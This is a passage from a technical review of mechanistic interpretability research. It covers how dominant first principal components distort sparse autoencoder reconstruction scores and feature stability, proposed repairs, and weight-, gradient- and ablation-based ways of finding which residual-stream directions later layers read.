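Researchers had already found this problem in cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is often used to judge whether a model represents two words as similar. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, split cosine similarity into contributions from individual coordinates in GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet. In two late layers of XLNet, one coordinate out of 768 contributed more than 99% of the average similarity between random tokens. They called such coordinates rogue dimensions and found that they took unusual values at full stops and at the first position. Subtracting each coordinate's average and dividing by its standard deviation brought the similarities closer to human judgements in nearly all layers.

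They also set each coordinate to zero in the last four layers and measured the KL divergence. In the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, removing the coordinates that dominated cosine similarity barely changed the predictions. Sun, Chen and colleagues, however, caused LLaMA2-7B to collapse by zeroing four numbers. The results probably differ because the LLaMA2-7B intervention was at layer 2, before most of the attention heads, whereas no heads remain after the final layer to use an attention sink. Removing a direction with huge variance can therefore have a large or small effect on the predictions.

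### The dominance factor

Delisle and Tan measured what this does to SAE scores. For each of their ten models, the largest of which was Llama-3.1-70B, they trained TopK SAEs on five million tokens of Wikipedia text from several random starting points. Since FVU is a weighted average over principal components, keeping PC1 separate and grouping all the others gives

$$\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{total}} = w_1\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{PC1}} + (1 - w_1)\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{content}},$$

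where $w_1$ is PC1's share of the variance. The SAEs rebuilt PC1 so accurately that errors along it made up less than 0.3% of the total squared error. Dropping that term leaves

$$\frac{\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{content}}}{\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{total}}} \approx \frac{1}{1 - w_1}.$$

This ratio, the dominance factor, is 10 when PC1 holds 90% of the variance and 100 when it holds 99%. The measured ratios agreed with the formula to within 0.2%.

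In Qwen-2.5-7B, PC1 holds 99.888% of the variance, so the formula predicts a factor of about 893. The measured total FVU is 0.000370 and the content FVU is 0.3298, a ratio of about 890. (The rounded figures given earlier would make it 33.0/0.04 = 825, because 0.037% rounds up to 0.04%.) Some other models are less extreme:

| Model | PC1's share of variance | Total variance explained | Variance outside PC1 left unexplained | Ratio of content to total FVU |
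|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.96% | 33.0% | 891 |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 99.56% | 14.1% | 32 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 99.17% | 25.5% | 31 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6% | 95.33% | 20.8% | 4.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 93.33% | 21.7% | 3.3 |

Of these five SAEs, the one for Qwen has the best total score and the worst content score. The one for Gemma-2-9B has the worst total score but scores better outside PC1 than the Qwen and Llama SAEs. The effect may also account for part of Heimersheim's finding that clustering explains 72 to 87% of the variance in Pythia-70M. PC1 holds 82% of the variance in that model's middle layer, so a description that did little more than separate the special tokens from the rest could score well.

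The size of the factor depends on the text as well as the model. Delisle and Tan cut their texts off at 128 tokens, which makes first tokens more common than in long documents. They also tested a public SAE for Pythia-160M on texts of different lengths. As the length rose from 128 to 2,049 tokens, PC1's share of the variance fell from 88% to 33%, and the share of total variance the SAE explained fell from 97.6% to 88.1%. The content FVU stayed between 17.8% and 19.4%, so most of the apparent drop in quality came from having fewer first tokens.

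Leaving out the first position reduced PC1's share from about 97% to 4% in GPT-2 and to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B. In Pythia-1.4B it only fell from 96% to 92%, and in Qwen-2.5-7B it stayed at 99.7%, presumably because these models also have massive activations at later tokens.

Image models have the same problem. DINOv2 is a transformer that splits images into patches, and PC1 holds 96% of the variance of its patch activations. SAEs left 1.3% of the total variance unexplained, but 34% of the variance outside PC1. Another version of DINOv2 has four extra "register" tokens, which the model can use for internal storage instead of background patches. In that version, PC1 holds only 4% of the variance, and SAEs left 43% of the total variance and 44% of the variance outside PC1 unexplained. The unexplained share of the total variance is about 33 times as high with registers, but the unexplained share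 of the variance outside PC1 is only about 1.3 times as high.

### Why the most damaging features fail to recur

Massive activations distort another common use of SAEs. To find out which features matter, researchers often set one feature's coefficient to zero in the reconstruction and measure how much the loss rises. One would expect the features whose removal raises the loss most to reappear in a second SAE trained from a different random initialization, since the model and the data should determine them most strongly.

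Delisle and Tan found the reverse. They counted a feature as recurring if its cosine similarity to at least one feature in the other SAE was 0.7 or higher. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 most damaging features failed to recur, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random. Qwen-2.5-7B and three of the Pythia models gave similar results. In the two Gemma models, where PC1 is least dominant, about 90% of the 50 most damaging features recurred.

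The reason is that there are many equally good ways to rebuild PC1. Let $v$ be the direction of PC1 and $u$ any direction perpendicular to it, and suppose an SAE has the two features

$$d_+ = \cos\theta\, v + \sin\theta\, u, \qquad d_- = \cos\theta\, v - \sin\theta\, u.$$

The autoencoder can rebuild an activation $a v$ exactly by giving both features the coefficient $a / (2\cos\theta)$, because the parts along $u$ cancel. TopK limits only how many features are active, so the training loss is the same for every choice of $u$ and $\theta$, and also for a single feature along $v$. With hundreds of directions available for $u$, two training runs are unlikely to end up with the same features.

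If $\theta$ is 60 degrees, each coefficient is $a$. Removing $d_+$ then leaves only the other feature, which contributes $0.5a$ along $v$ and $-0.87a$ along $u$. The reconstruction loses half of its PC1 component and gains a large error along $u$, where the original activation had no component. When $a$ is in the thousands, this error can be far larger than the normal variation outside PC1. Removing both features would leave no error along $u$.

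Real SAEs use more than two features to do this. Delisle and Tan found between 38 and 106 features per model that jointly rebuild PC1, which they call "tiles". These were about 1% of the features in use. On GPT-2's longest activations, about 63 of the 64 active features were at least slightly aligned with PC1 (a squared cosine of 0.01 or more).

One experiment tested whether broken cancellation causes the damage by removing only the part of each top-50 feature's contribution that lies outside PC1, which leaves the reconstruction of PC1 intact. This reproduced 88 to 100% of the damage in four models and 71 to 107% across all nine tested. In GPT-2, the effects of removing the 50 features one at a time added up to 4.83 nats. The total was 4.71 nats when only the parts outside PC1 were removed and 0.06 when only the parts along PC1 were removed. A high damage score for one of these features therefore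 mostly reflects an error that the ablation introduces.

PC1 can still matter a great deal to the model. In Qwen-2.5-7B, removing 141 partly aligned features together raised the loss by 7.7 nats. Removing only their parts along PC1 raised it by 6.1, and removing only the parts outside PC1 raised it by 0.7, as one would expect if the outside parts largely cancel. In GPT-2, however, removing the parts outside PC1 still did more damage than removing the parts along it for a broader group of 455 features.

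The instability also depends on the kind of ablation. One method replaces an active feature's value with another positive value that it takes elsewhere, instead of setting it to zero. With this method, 83% of GPT-2's top 50 recurred, but only 27.5% of Pythia-1.4B's did.

### Repairs

Delisle and Tan's most thorough proposed repair is PC1 bypass. They subtract each activation's PC1 component, train the SAE on what is left, and add the exact component back before passing the reconstruction to the model. In the models where the top features had recurred less often than average, the share of the top 50 features that recurred rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. Content FVU fell in every model, by 33.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B (from 33.0% to 21.8%) and by 0.8 to 4.9% in the others. The loss added by substituting the reconstruction also fell, by 44% in Qwen and by 0.6 to 11% in the others.

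Bypass probably improves content FVU mostly because the sparse features no longer have to rebuild PC1. It also gives the reconstruction one extra number per token, but this explains only a minority of the improvement. When the total was held at 64, with 63 sparse features plus the PC1 component, bypass kept 99.4% of the improvement for Qwen and 68 to 80% for three other models.

For an existing SAE, the ranking can omit features whose squared cosine with PC1 is at least 0.01. This excludes 0.7 to 3.9% of features, and 77.5 to 96% of the new top 50 recur. The selected features individually do much less damage (0.013 nats on average in GPT-2, down from 0.097), as expected if the old scores mostly measured broken cancellation.

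In the two-feature example, penalising the size of the coefficients during training favours a feature that points along PC1, because the coefficients add up to $|a|/\cos\theta$, which is smallest when $\theta$ is zero. Adding this penalty to TopK SAEs for GPT-2 raised recurrence among the top 50 from 6.4% to 94.9% and changed the reconstruction error by less than 1%. SAEs with the older design that Cunningham and colleagues used, in which such a penalty is the only source of sparsity, had recurrence rates of 95 to 100% in all eight models tested. But the penalty did not replace the tiles with a single feature. The number of partly aligned features in GPT-2 rose from 65 to about 1,300, and they still made up 73% of the top 50. Different runs now mostly found the same partly aligned features, which the two-feature argument doesn't fully explain.

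None of these repairs makes total FVU informative. GPT-2's total FVU is about 0.4% and its content FVU about 14%, with or without bypass. Anyone who uses these repairs still has to report content FVU separately.

Whitening changes the weights directly. It rotates the activations onto their principal components and divides each component by its standard deviation, so that all of them have variance 1. With $d$ dimensions, the FVU of the whitened activations is

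$$\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{white}} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_i \frac{e_i}{\lambda_i},$$

a plain average of the FVUs along the separate components. Sarawatula and Klindt (2025), in *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, whitened activations from Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B before training SAEs on them. For SAEs with a coefficient penalty, variance explained fell from 81.3% to 77.2%, and a benchmark score for how well the model predicts text from the reconstruction fell from 0.980 to 0.954. The accuracy of classifiers that use a single feature rose from 75.7% to 81.2%. The lower variance score thus came with a real loss of fidelity, and they suggest that whitening may spend capacity on directions that contain only noise. They also undo the whitening before computing the reconstruction error for training, so that error still gives high-variance directions more weight.

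Delisle and Tan got a different result with a milder form of whitening on Qwen-2.5-7B. Content error fell by 39.4%, while total error rose to 2.4 times its previous value. The model's loss on the reconstructions fell from 2.505 to 2.465, so the model predicted text worse with the SAE that had the lower total FVU.

### Released dictionaries

Published SAEs mostly avoid inflation on this scale because their developers normalise the activations or leave out the special tokens. Delisle and Tan tested 44 SAEs from four public collections on Wikipedia text. The median ratio of content FVU to total FVU was between 1.02 and 1.05 for Gemma Scope, Llama Scope (SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B) and OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs. Some middle layers had higher ratios, such as 1.56 at layer 21 of Gemma-2-9B. The median was 2.1 for Gemma Scope 2, Google's later collection for the Gemma 3 models.

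The tests on the Gemma and Llama collections exclude tokens that mark the start or end of a text, as the developers do. Excluding these tokens lowers PC1's share of the variance in Gemma-2-2B's middle layer from 77% to 15%. OpenAI's SAEs instead rescale every activation to the same length. The same GPT-2 SAE has a ratio of 1.03 when the error is measured on the rescaled activations and 10.9 when it is measured on the original ones.

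Qwen Scope, a collection of SAEs for Qwen models, had a median ratio of 98.8 on unfiltered text. Its developers removed extremely long activations before training but did not publish the cutoff. Removing the longest 0.8% of activations lowered the ratio to about 1.03 at the early and middle layers. At layer 18, one of these SAEs leaves 28% of the variance unexplained on filtered text but only 15% on unfiltered text, so it appears to do better when the text includes tokens unlike any in its training data. But its content FVU on the unfiltered text is 15.7, so its squared error outside PC1 is nearly 16 times the variance there.

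Filtering therefore gives an accurate score for ordinary tokens but doesn't measure reconstruction of the tokens it removes. In a test on GPT-2, an SAE trained without the longest activations was about as good as a standard one on ordinary tokens. But when its reconstructions replaced the activations at every token, the model's loss was 5.32, compared with 4.11 for the standard SAE. When running a model on reconstructions from an SAE trained on filtered activations, it is probably better to keep the original activations at the excluded tokens.

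### What content FVU leaves unmeasured

Content FVU still weights the remaining directions by their variance. In the earlier example, directions A, B and C had variances of 96, 3 and 1, so excluding A leaves a total of 4. A reconstruction that loses C has a content FVU of 25%, and one that loses B has 75%, even though losing C changes the output by 0.5 nats and losing B by only 0.03. Neither score is close to perfect anymore, but they still rank the two reconstructions in the wrong order. Whitening would give B and C equal weight, which is also wrong.

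Content FVU also ignores any error along PC1. Whitening lowered GPT-2's content FVU from 13.7% to 13.4%, but the loss on its reconstructions rose from 4.114 to 4.136. Total FVU also rose, which implies that the whitened SAE was less accurate along PC1. This may be why the loss increased. Bypass avoids this error by restoring PC1 exactly.

Across models, neither total FVU nor content FVU predicts how much substitution raises the loss. Among the nine models for which Delisle and Tan report all three measures, the rank correlation with the rise in loss is about −0.1 for total FVU and 0.15 for content FVU. Nine models are too few to distinguish either number from zero. Qwen-2.5-7B has the highest content FVU of the nine (33.0%), but its loss rises by 0.115 nats, less than the 0.176 for Pythia-70M, which has the lowest (11.3%). Differences in the models' sensitivity to substitution could explain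 this.

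## How can one find the directions that later layers read?

To weight directions by their effect on the model instead of their variance, we need to know which ones the later layers respond to. A component's weight matrices show which directions it can read, and gradients show how much a small step along each direction changes the output on a given text.

### Read subspaces in the weights

An attention head reads the stream through three matrices, $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$, which turn the activation $x$ into a query $W_Q^\top x$, a key $W_K^\top x$ and a value $W_V^\top x$. At each position, the head compares the query with the keys at that position and earlier ones to determine where to attend. It then averages the values from the positions it attends to and writes the result to the stream through a fourth matrix, $W_O$.

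Adding a vector $v$ to an attention head's input changes the query by $W_Q^\top v$, which is zero exactly when $v$ is perpendicular to every column of $W_Q$. The columns of $W_Q$ therefore span the subspace that the head's queries read, and the columns of $W_K$ and $W_V$ span the subspaces for keys and values. In GPT-2 Small, each of these subspaces has 64 dimensions, out of 768 in the residual stream. An MLP neuron reads only the direction of its input vector $r$, because it applies a nonlinear function to the dot product $r \cdot x$.

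Attention heads in the same layer may partly divide the residual stream between them. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) compares the heads of one layer and finds weak evidence that they read from distinct subspaces and write to slightly less distinct ones.

Elhage and colleagues introduced a composition score to test whether one head reads what an earlier head writes. With $W$ for the writer's matrix and $R$ for the reader's,

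$$C = \frac{\|RW\|}{\|R\|\,\|W\|},$$

where $\|\cdot\|$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. A writing head has $W = W_O W_V^\top$. For the reading head, $R$ is $W_Q W_K^\top$ if the signal enters through the keys, the transpose of that matrix if it enters through the queries, and $W_O W_V^\top$ if it enters through the values. For two neurons, $C$ is simply the absolute cosine between the direction that one writes and the direction that the other reads.

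Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, rewrites the score as

$$C^2 = \sum_{k,l} p_k\, q_l \cos^2\theta_{kl}.$$

Here $p_k$ is the share of the reader's squared weight on its $k$-th input direction, $q_l$ is the share of the writer's squared weight on its $l$-th output direction, and $\theta_{kl}$ is the angle between the two directions. Suppose a reader has 90% of its squared weight on one direction and 10% on a perpendicular one. Its $C^2$ is 0.9 with a neuron that writes along the first direction and 0.1 with one that writes along the second.

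The formula also gives the expected score for random orientations. A direction's squared cosines with any full set of $d$ perpendicular axes add up to 1, so the squared cosine between two randomly oriented directions averages $1/d$. Since $C^2$ is a weighted average of squared cosines, $\mathbb{E}[C^2] = 1/d$ whatever the weights. For GPT-2 Small this is $1/768$, which corresponds to a $C$ of about 0.036.

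### A census of writers and readers

Wang computed the score for every pair of components in which one can write to the other, including the neurons and the embedding and unembedding matrices. This was done for seven models from the GPT-2, GPT-Neo and Pythia families, with up to 6.9 billion parameters. In each model, 70 to 89% of head pairs had a $C^2$ more than two standard deviations from chance. In randomly initialised models, only 2 to 3% of pairs were that far from chance in either direction.

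Many of these pairs are less aligned than chance. In GPT-2 Small, 55% of pairs were above chance and 34% below when the signal entered through the keys. When it entered through the values, only 25% were above and 65% below, so most heads compute their values from directions that a typical earlier head hardly writes to. In two Pythia models with public training checkpoints, the above-chance pairs appeared within the first 1,000 steps. The below-chance pairs first appeared between steps 1,000 and 4,000 and became more common until the end of training.

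A pair of heads can be "far from chance" and still be only weakly connected. Suppose two heads in GPT-2 Small each spread their weight evenly over 64 dimensions. The standard deviation of $C^2$ over random orientations is then only about 2% of its average, so a pair 4% above chance already counts as far from chance. (Real heads have uneven weights, which makes the spread larger.) To pick out individual connections, Wang used a stricter test that compared each pair with other pairs of the same kind and the same distance between layers. The test selected 1,051 of 28,512 candidate connections between GPT-2 Small's heads.

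The selected connections reflect how the model works, at least for one ability. Induction heads let a model copy whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. When Wang grouped GPT-2 Small's heads by their connections, one group of 30 contained all five heads that behavioural tests identify as induction heads. Fixing the outputs of all 30 heads at their averages removed 94.7% of the model's advantage on repeated random text, compared with 60.8% for the five induction heads alone and a median of 1.9% for random sets of 30 heads. The group therefore included supporting heads that the behavioural tests missed.

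The census also shows that layers at different depths read different directions. In GPT-2 Small, the heads in layers 1 and 2 read the positional embeddings, which encode where a token is in the text, more strongly than chance. Almost all other heads read them less strongly than chance. Neurons in later layers read the token embeddings more strongly than neurons in earlier ones. So a direction could matter to the next layer but hardly matter to the ones after it.

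### Why no direction is simply unread

In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) looked for a subspace of the residual stream that GPT-2 Small ignores completely after layer 8, and found none. There is therefore no ignored subspace at that point that one could leave out of the reconstruction error when grading SAEs. The layers are numbered from 0 to 11, so three layers of 12 heads remain. Their query matrices have $36 \times 64 = 2{,}304$ columns in a space of 768 dimensions, and together these columns span the whole stream.

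Inside each of GPT-2 Small's MLP sublayers, however, one matrix maps the activations of 3,072 neurons back to the 768 dimensions of the residual stream. At least 2,304 dimensions of the activation space therefore have no effect on anything later, which can make some intervention experiments misleading.

For the residual stream, the useful questions are how strongly later components read a direction and which components read it. Makelov and colleagues studied the second question on a single task. When a sentence introduces Mary and John and then stops just before naming the person John gave something to, GPT-2 Small predicts "Mary". Earlier research had found that three "name mover" heads do most of the copying of the name, and the queries of these heads together read only 192 dimensions.

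Makelov and colleagues then looked for the direction from which these heads read whether the right name came first or second. One candidate was the gradient of the heads' attention, the direction in the stream that shifts their attention between the names the most. They trained the other candidate so that replacing an activation's component along it with the component from a sentence with the names swapped would switch the model's answer. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.78. About 98% of the gradient direction's length and 91% of the trained direction's lay in the 192-dimensional read subspace, compared with about 50% for a random direction.

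Swapping the component along the trained direction reduced the model's preference for the right name by 141%, reversing the preference. Swapping only the part of the direction inside the read subspace reduced it by 128%, and swapping only the part outside reduced it by 14%. The read subspace of three heads therefore explains most of the effect for this task, although it has only a quarter of the stream's dimensions. It doesn't show what the model reads in other tasks.

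To compare how strongly heads read different directions, one can measure $\|R^\top v\|^2/\|R\|^2$, the fraction of the squared weight in a head's query, key or value matrix $R$ that lies along a unit direction $v$. Wang's "reader-writer PCA" adds up such fractions over all heads' read and write matrices to find directions that many of them share. The fractions are usually small but not zero, and a weakly read direction can still matter if activations vary enough along it.

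### The directions that the output hardly reads

The last component to read the stream is the unembedding, the matrix that turns the final stream into logits. Its singular value decomposition gives a set of perpendicular directions in the stream. Each direction's singular value is the length of the logit change caused by a unit step along it. *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (Cancedda, 2024) examined these values in the LLaMA2 models. One singular value is far larger than the others, and its direction mostly reflects how common each token is. The remaining values decline noticeably only at the very end. Cancedda called the 5% of directions with the smallest values "dark" (256 of 5,120 in the 13-billion-parameter model).

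Later layers can depend on the dark directions even though these have little effect on the logits. Cancedda removed them from the stream after a given layer on 405 English texts. Removing them soon after layer 3 raised the loss sharply, because the MLP in that layer writes a very long, almost entirely dark vector at the first token, and later heads use that token as an attention sink. The last few layers then erase the vector before it can reach the unembedding.

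Two further experiments support this explanation. In the first, Cancedda replaced the dark components with those from the same position in another text. This changes them at every token except the first, whose activation is the same in all texts. Restoring the original dark components then no longer greatly reduced the loss. In the second, Cancedda removed the dark components only at the first token, and restoring them again greatly reduced the loss.

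Attention heads therefore read the dark directions strongly, although the unembedding reads them weakly. Keeping them and dropping a different 25% of directions after layer 12 raised the loss from 2.47 to 2.74. Cancedda considers this loss low, given how much of the stream is missing. But perplexity still rose 31%, so the model was using at least some of the dropped directions too.

Large singular values can mislead as well, because they include logit changes that have little or no effect on the probabilities.

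### Choosing the units of length

All of these strengths are per unit of distance, so they depend on how one measures distance in the stream. One can stretch a direction and compensate in the weights without changing the model's behaviour. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, start from a version of this problem at the last layer. The model's probabilities depend only on the dot products between the final activation $\lambda$ and each token's unembedding vector $\gamma$. Multiplying every $\gamma$ by an invertible matrix $A$ and every $\lambda$ by $A^{-\top}$ (the inverse of its transpose) leaves these products unchanged but changes ordinary lengths and angles.

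They therefore look for an inner product, a rule for computing lengths and angles, that fits the meaning of the tokens. Concepts that can vary independently, such as a word's language and its gender, should have perpendicular directions. For example, the direction from "king" to "queen" should be perpendicular to the direction from "king" to its French translation "roi". They call any inner product with this property a causal inner product.

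To find one, they assume that the values of two such concepts are independent for a word drawn uniformly from the vocabulary. For example, learning that a random word is French should give no information about its gender. This still leaves as many free parameters as the stream has dimensions. They have no principle for setting these, and choose the simple form

$$\langle \gamma, \gamma' \rangle_C = \gamma^\top \mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1} \gamma',$$

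where $\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)$ is the covariance of the unembedding vectors over the vocabulary.

This formula applies to differences between unembedding vectors. A change $\delta$ in the activation transforms in the opposite way, so its squared length is $\delta^\top \mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)\, \delta$, with no inverse. This is the variance of the logit changes when every token has equal weight, and it is what the sensitivity matrix $G$ gives at the last layer if the model assigns every token the same probability. The causal inner product and $G$ are therefore closely related, but $G$ weights tokens by the model's predicted probabilities, which are usually concentrated on a few tokens.

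In later work, Sarkar and Deka define the causal inner product differently, as $u^\top \mathbb{E}[J^\top J]\, v$, where $J$ is the Jacobian of the logits with respect to an activation at any layer. Park and colleagues use no Jacobian and prove nothing about earlier layers. The two versions are similar at the last layer. If we ignore normalisation, $J$ is the unembedding there, so $J^\top J$ is the vocabulary size times $\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)$ computed without subtracting the average vector.

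The evidence that this inner product captures meaning is disputed. The LessWrong post *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that the perpendicular directions Park and colleagues observe occur almost everywhere, including where they shouldn't. This is plausible because two random directions in the 4,096 dimensions of LLaMA2-7B typically have a cosine of only about 0.016. Finding that two concepts are nearly perpendicular is therefore weak evidence about their meaning.

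### Averaging gradients over text

Gradients take into account everything between an activation and the output, including the attention heads that the unembedding's singular values leave out. For each input, the squared length of the logit change per unit step along $v$ is $v^\top J^\top J v$. Averaging over inputs gives the matrix

$$\Sigma = \mathbb{E}[J^\top J].$$

Its eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues are the directions to which the logits respond most strongly on average. Sarkar and Deka define the "causal dimensionality" of a layer as the effective rank of $\Sigma$. To compute it, one divides the eigenvalues by their sum to get shares $\bar\lambda_i$ and takes

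$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i \bar\lambda_i \ln \bar\lambda_i\Big).$$

Four equal eigenvalues give an effective rank of 4. If one of the four makes up 97% of the total and the others 1% each, the effective rank is only 1.2, even though all four directions still have some effect.

Unlike $G$, $\Sigma$ leaves out the conversion from logits to probabilities. In Gemma-2-2B, which has a 256,000-token vocabulary, a change that raises every logit by 1 adds 256,000 to the squared length under $\Sigma$ but doesn't change the prediction. $G$ is therefore better for measuring changes in the model's output.

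Sarkar and Deka considered $\Sigma$ too expensive to compute, since it takes about 2,300 backward passes per input for this model. They estimated the number of causally important directions from SAEs instead. (Estimating $G$ is cheaper. The method mentioned earlier, which uses loss gradients for next tokens drawn from the model's own predictions, takes one backward pass per draw.)

They used seven SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with between 16,384 and 1,048,576 features. To score each feature, they multiplied its coefficient by the slope of the output change with respect to that coefficient, took the absolute value, and averaged over 200 texts. They counted a feature as causally active if its score was above a fixed threshold, set so that the top 2% of features in the smallest SAE would pass.

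| | Smallest SAE | Largest SAE | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features available | 16,384 | 1,048,576 | 64 times |
| Features that fire on more than 0.01% of tokens | 15,973 | 249,566 | 15.6 times |
| Causally active features | 328 | 1,427 | 4.35 times |

Sarkar and Deka conclude that wider SAEs mostly add features that fire without affecting the output much, but the way they computed the score suggests another explanation. They chose SAEs with the same average number of active features per token, so in an SAE 64 times as wide, the average feature is active one sixty-fourth as often. The score averages over all inputs, including those where the feature is off, so it would fall even if every feature had the same effect whenever it was active. Fewer features would then pass a fixed threshold.

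The result also depends on the threshold. At a tenth of the original threshold, the number of causally active features grew by a factor of 21.4, more than the number of firing features did. At 0.3 times the original threshold, it grew by a factor of 12.3, and the experiment failed its preregistered robustness test. An appendix reports growth by a factor of only 4.0 to 4.7 for thresholds from a quarter to four times the original, which is hard to reconcile with these figures.

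To estimate the causal dimensionality, they fitted a saturating curve to the counts for the four widest SAEs. The curve levels off at 1,990, or 86% of the stream's 2,304 dimensions. The 95% interval runs from 545 to 5,130, or from about a quarter of the stream's dimensions to more than twice as many as it has. The estimate can exceed the number of dimensions because the method counts features, and many features can point in similar directions. With the ordinary Gemma Scope SAEs, in which wider versions use more features per token, the count rose from 328 to 28,801. It is therefore doubtful that the curve's plateau measures a number of dimensions.

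Sarkar and Deka also claim that causal dimensionality doesn't grow with model size, but their threshold fixed the count they rely on. Gemma-2-9B had 328 causally active features, like the smaller model, because they reset its threshold to the top 2%, and 2% of 16,384 is 328 for any model, as they acknowledge. The count is the same at all eight layers they tested for the same reason. The two models' score distributions do seem to have similar shapes. Applying the larger model's threshold to the smaller one gave 336 features, but this comparison used only one SAE width.

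Two control experiments suggest that the count depends at least as much on how often features are active as on which directions they point in. Replacing the SAE's learned directions with random ones reduced the count only from 328 to 225. Replacing the encoder with a random one, which made nearly all features active, raised it to 3,040. In a toy model with 50 known causal directions, none of the 24 trained SAEs recovered any of them.

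The *FishBack* figures for GPT-2 Small describe only single contexts, so they don't show how many directions matter on average. A direct calculation of the eigenvalues, averaged over a large body of text, would be more informative.

### What weights and gradients miss

Wang acknowledges that the census shows which connections the weights allow, not whether the model uses them on a given text. For example, a head may read a direction strongly through its queries, but this has no effect if the keys those queries are compared with are all alike in that text.

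Gradients measure the effect of small changes to the activations that occur, so they miss neurons that only a larger change would switch on. Similarly, when an attention head puts almost all its attention on one token, a small change barely shifts that attention, but a larger one may move it to another token. The model's weights would show the connections to both the neurons and the head.

The two sources can also disagree in the other direction, because several strong connections may cancel. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) describes a feature that fires mainly on line breaks in blocks of code. The largest positive weights into it come from the token's position, but position has little effect on when it fires. Position reaches the feature both directly and through attention, and the two contributions nearly cancel, leaving a roughly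 constant sum.

### Interference weights

A stream with fewer dimensions than concepts can also create connections that serve no purpose, because the concepts' directions overlap and a component that reads one also picks up a little of others. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call these connections interference weights and consider them a central obstacle to understanding a model from its weights.

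Turner and colleagues looked for them in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. They split its MLP into 4,096 features and multiplied out the matrices that connect tokens, positions, features and logits. This gave about 331 million "virtual weights", each describing the direct effect of one unit on another. They measured two properties of these weights:

- Effectiveness is the estimated KL divergence from removing the weight. If $a$ is the weight's contribution to the logits, effectiveness is $\tfrac{1}{2}\mathbb{E}[a^\top F a]$, the same second-order formula as before with $a$ in place of $\Delta z$.
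- Helpfulness is the average rise in loss when one removes the weight. It is negative if the weight makes the predictions worse.

The token "IN" shows that the size of a weight can be a poor guide to its effect on predictions. Its largest direct connection to the output raises the logit of "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. This weight can therefore only make predictions worse, but it does little damage because other paths almost always outweigh it. It is about a thousandth as effective as the token's most effective weights. Ranking the weights by effectiveness moves plausible endings such as "T" and "E" to the top. For some other units, such as a feature for Chinese text, the largest weights were already the useful ones.

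Removing the least effective 70% of virtual weights raised the loss by about 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by less than 0.1. The most effective weights were nearly always helpful, but the middle range included both helpful and harmful weights, which effectiveness alone couldn't separate. Nearly half of a random sample of weights were helpful on average, which leaves far more connections to interpret than the original model has parameters.

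A copy meant to reproduce the model's behaviour should keep the effective connections even when they are harmful. A copy that drops the harmful ones may have a lower loss than the original model, but its predictions are different. Grading it by the change in loss would treat this as an improvement, even though KL divergence would show an error.

The measurements came from a tiny model without normalisation layers, and Turner and colleagues say such measurements don't scale well to the largest models. A method that needs less computation weights each connection by how often the two features it links are active together. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) applies this method to two features that both fire on the word "green" and promote similar tokens. Suppressing one of them changed the model's answer about the colour of grass from green to red, while suppressing the other had no effect.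 The second feature's strongest connections led to features for hexadecimal colour codes, and suppressing it changed the answer when the model was asked for the code for green.

Anthropic then gave Claude Opus 4.7 ten groups of three to five similar-looking features and asked it to rank the features in each group by how likely they were to change the model's answer. On a scale where 0 is perfect and random guessing averages 0.5, Claude scored 0.457 when it saw only the texts that activate each feature most. Adding the feature's downstream connections improved the score to 0.381, and also adding the tokens it promotes improved it to 0.355. The test is small and Anthropic presents it as preliminary, but it suggests that knowing where a feature's output goes helps somewhat in predicting its effect.

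## What happens when high-variance or low-variance directions are removed?

Removing some directions and running the model without them is a more direct test of which directions matter than looking at weights or gradients, which can only suggest an answer. Researchers using principal components run either a keep-only test, which projects the activations onto the top components and discards the rest, or a delete-only test, which removes the top components and keeps the rest. People cite both when they argue about whether higher-variance directions matter more, although the two tests remove opposite sets of directions.

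### What each test can prove

Suppose the experimenter fixes the removed components at their averages. With $\lambda_i$ for the variance along component $i$ and $s_i$ for its sensitivity, the costs for small errors are

$$\text{keep only the top } k:\ \sum_{i>k} \lambda_i s_i, \qquad \text{delete the top } k:\ \sum_{i\le k} \lambda_i s_i.$$

The two sums have no terms in common, so neither result determines the other. In the earlier example, directions A, B and C had variances of 96, 3 and 1 and sensitivities of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.5. Keeping only A preserves 96% of the variance but raises the loss by 0.53 nats, while deleting A raises it by 0.096. If A's sensitivity were 0.05 instead, A would be the most important of the three directions and deleting it would raise the loss by 4.8 nats, but keeping only A would still raise it by 0.53.

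If the model's predictions survive when only the top components are kept, those components are sufficient, at least on that text. If the predictions are ruined, the model needs something in the discarded directions, and it may or may not also need the top components. Deleting the top components tests whether the model needs them, but not whether they are enough on their own. If the deletion does no harm, that is only weak evidence that the model doesn't use them, because other directions may carry the same information.

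An edit can do damage by producing activations unlike any the model normally processes, as well as by removing information. In that case, the damage depends heavily on the replacement value. In LLaMA2-7B, for example, setting the massive activations to zero ruined the predictions, while fixing them at their averages did almost no harm. So a model can depend heavily on a large value while making almost no use of how that value varies between texts.

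### Keeping only the top components

Salfati projected GPT-2's residual stream in blocks 3 to 8 onto its top principal components, removing the rest (a block is one attention sublayer and one MLP). The last column below shows the rise in loss, calculated as the logarithm of the ratio of perplexity to baseline perplexity.

| Dimensions kept, of 768 | Variance kept | Perplexity | Rise in loss (nats) |
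|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | about 95% | 3,441 | 4.29 |
| 64 | about 99% | 524 | 2.41 |
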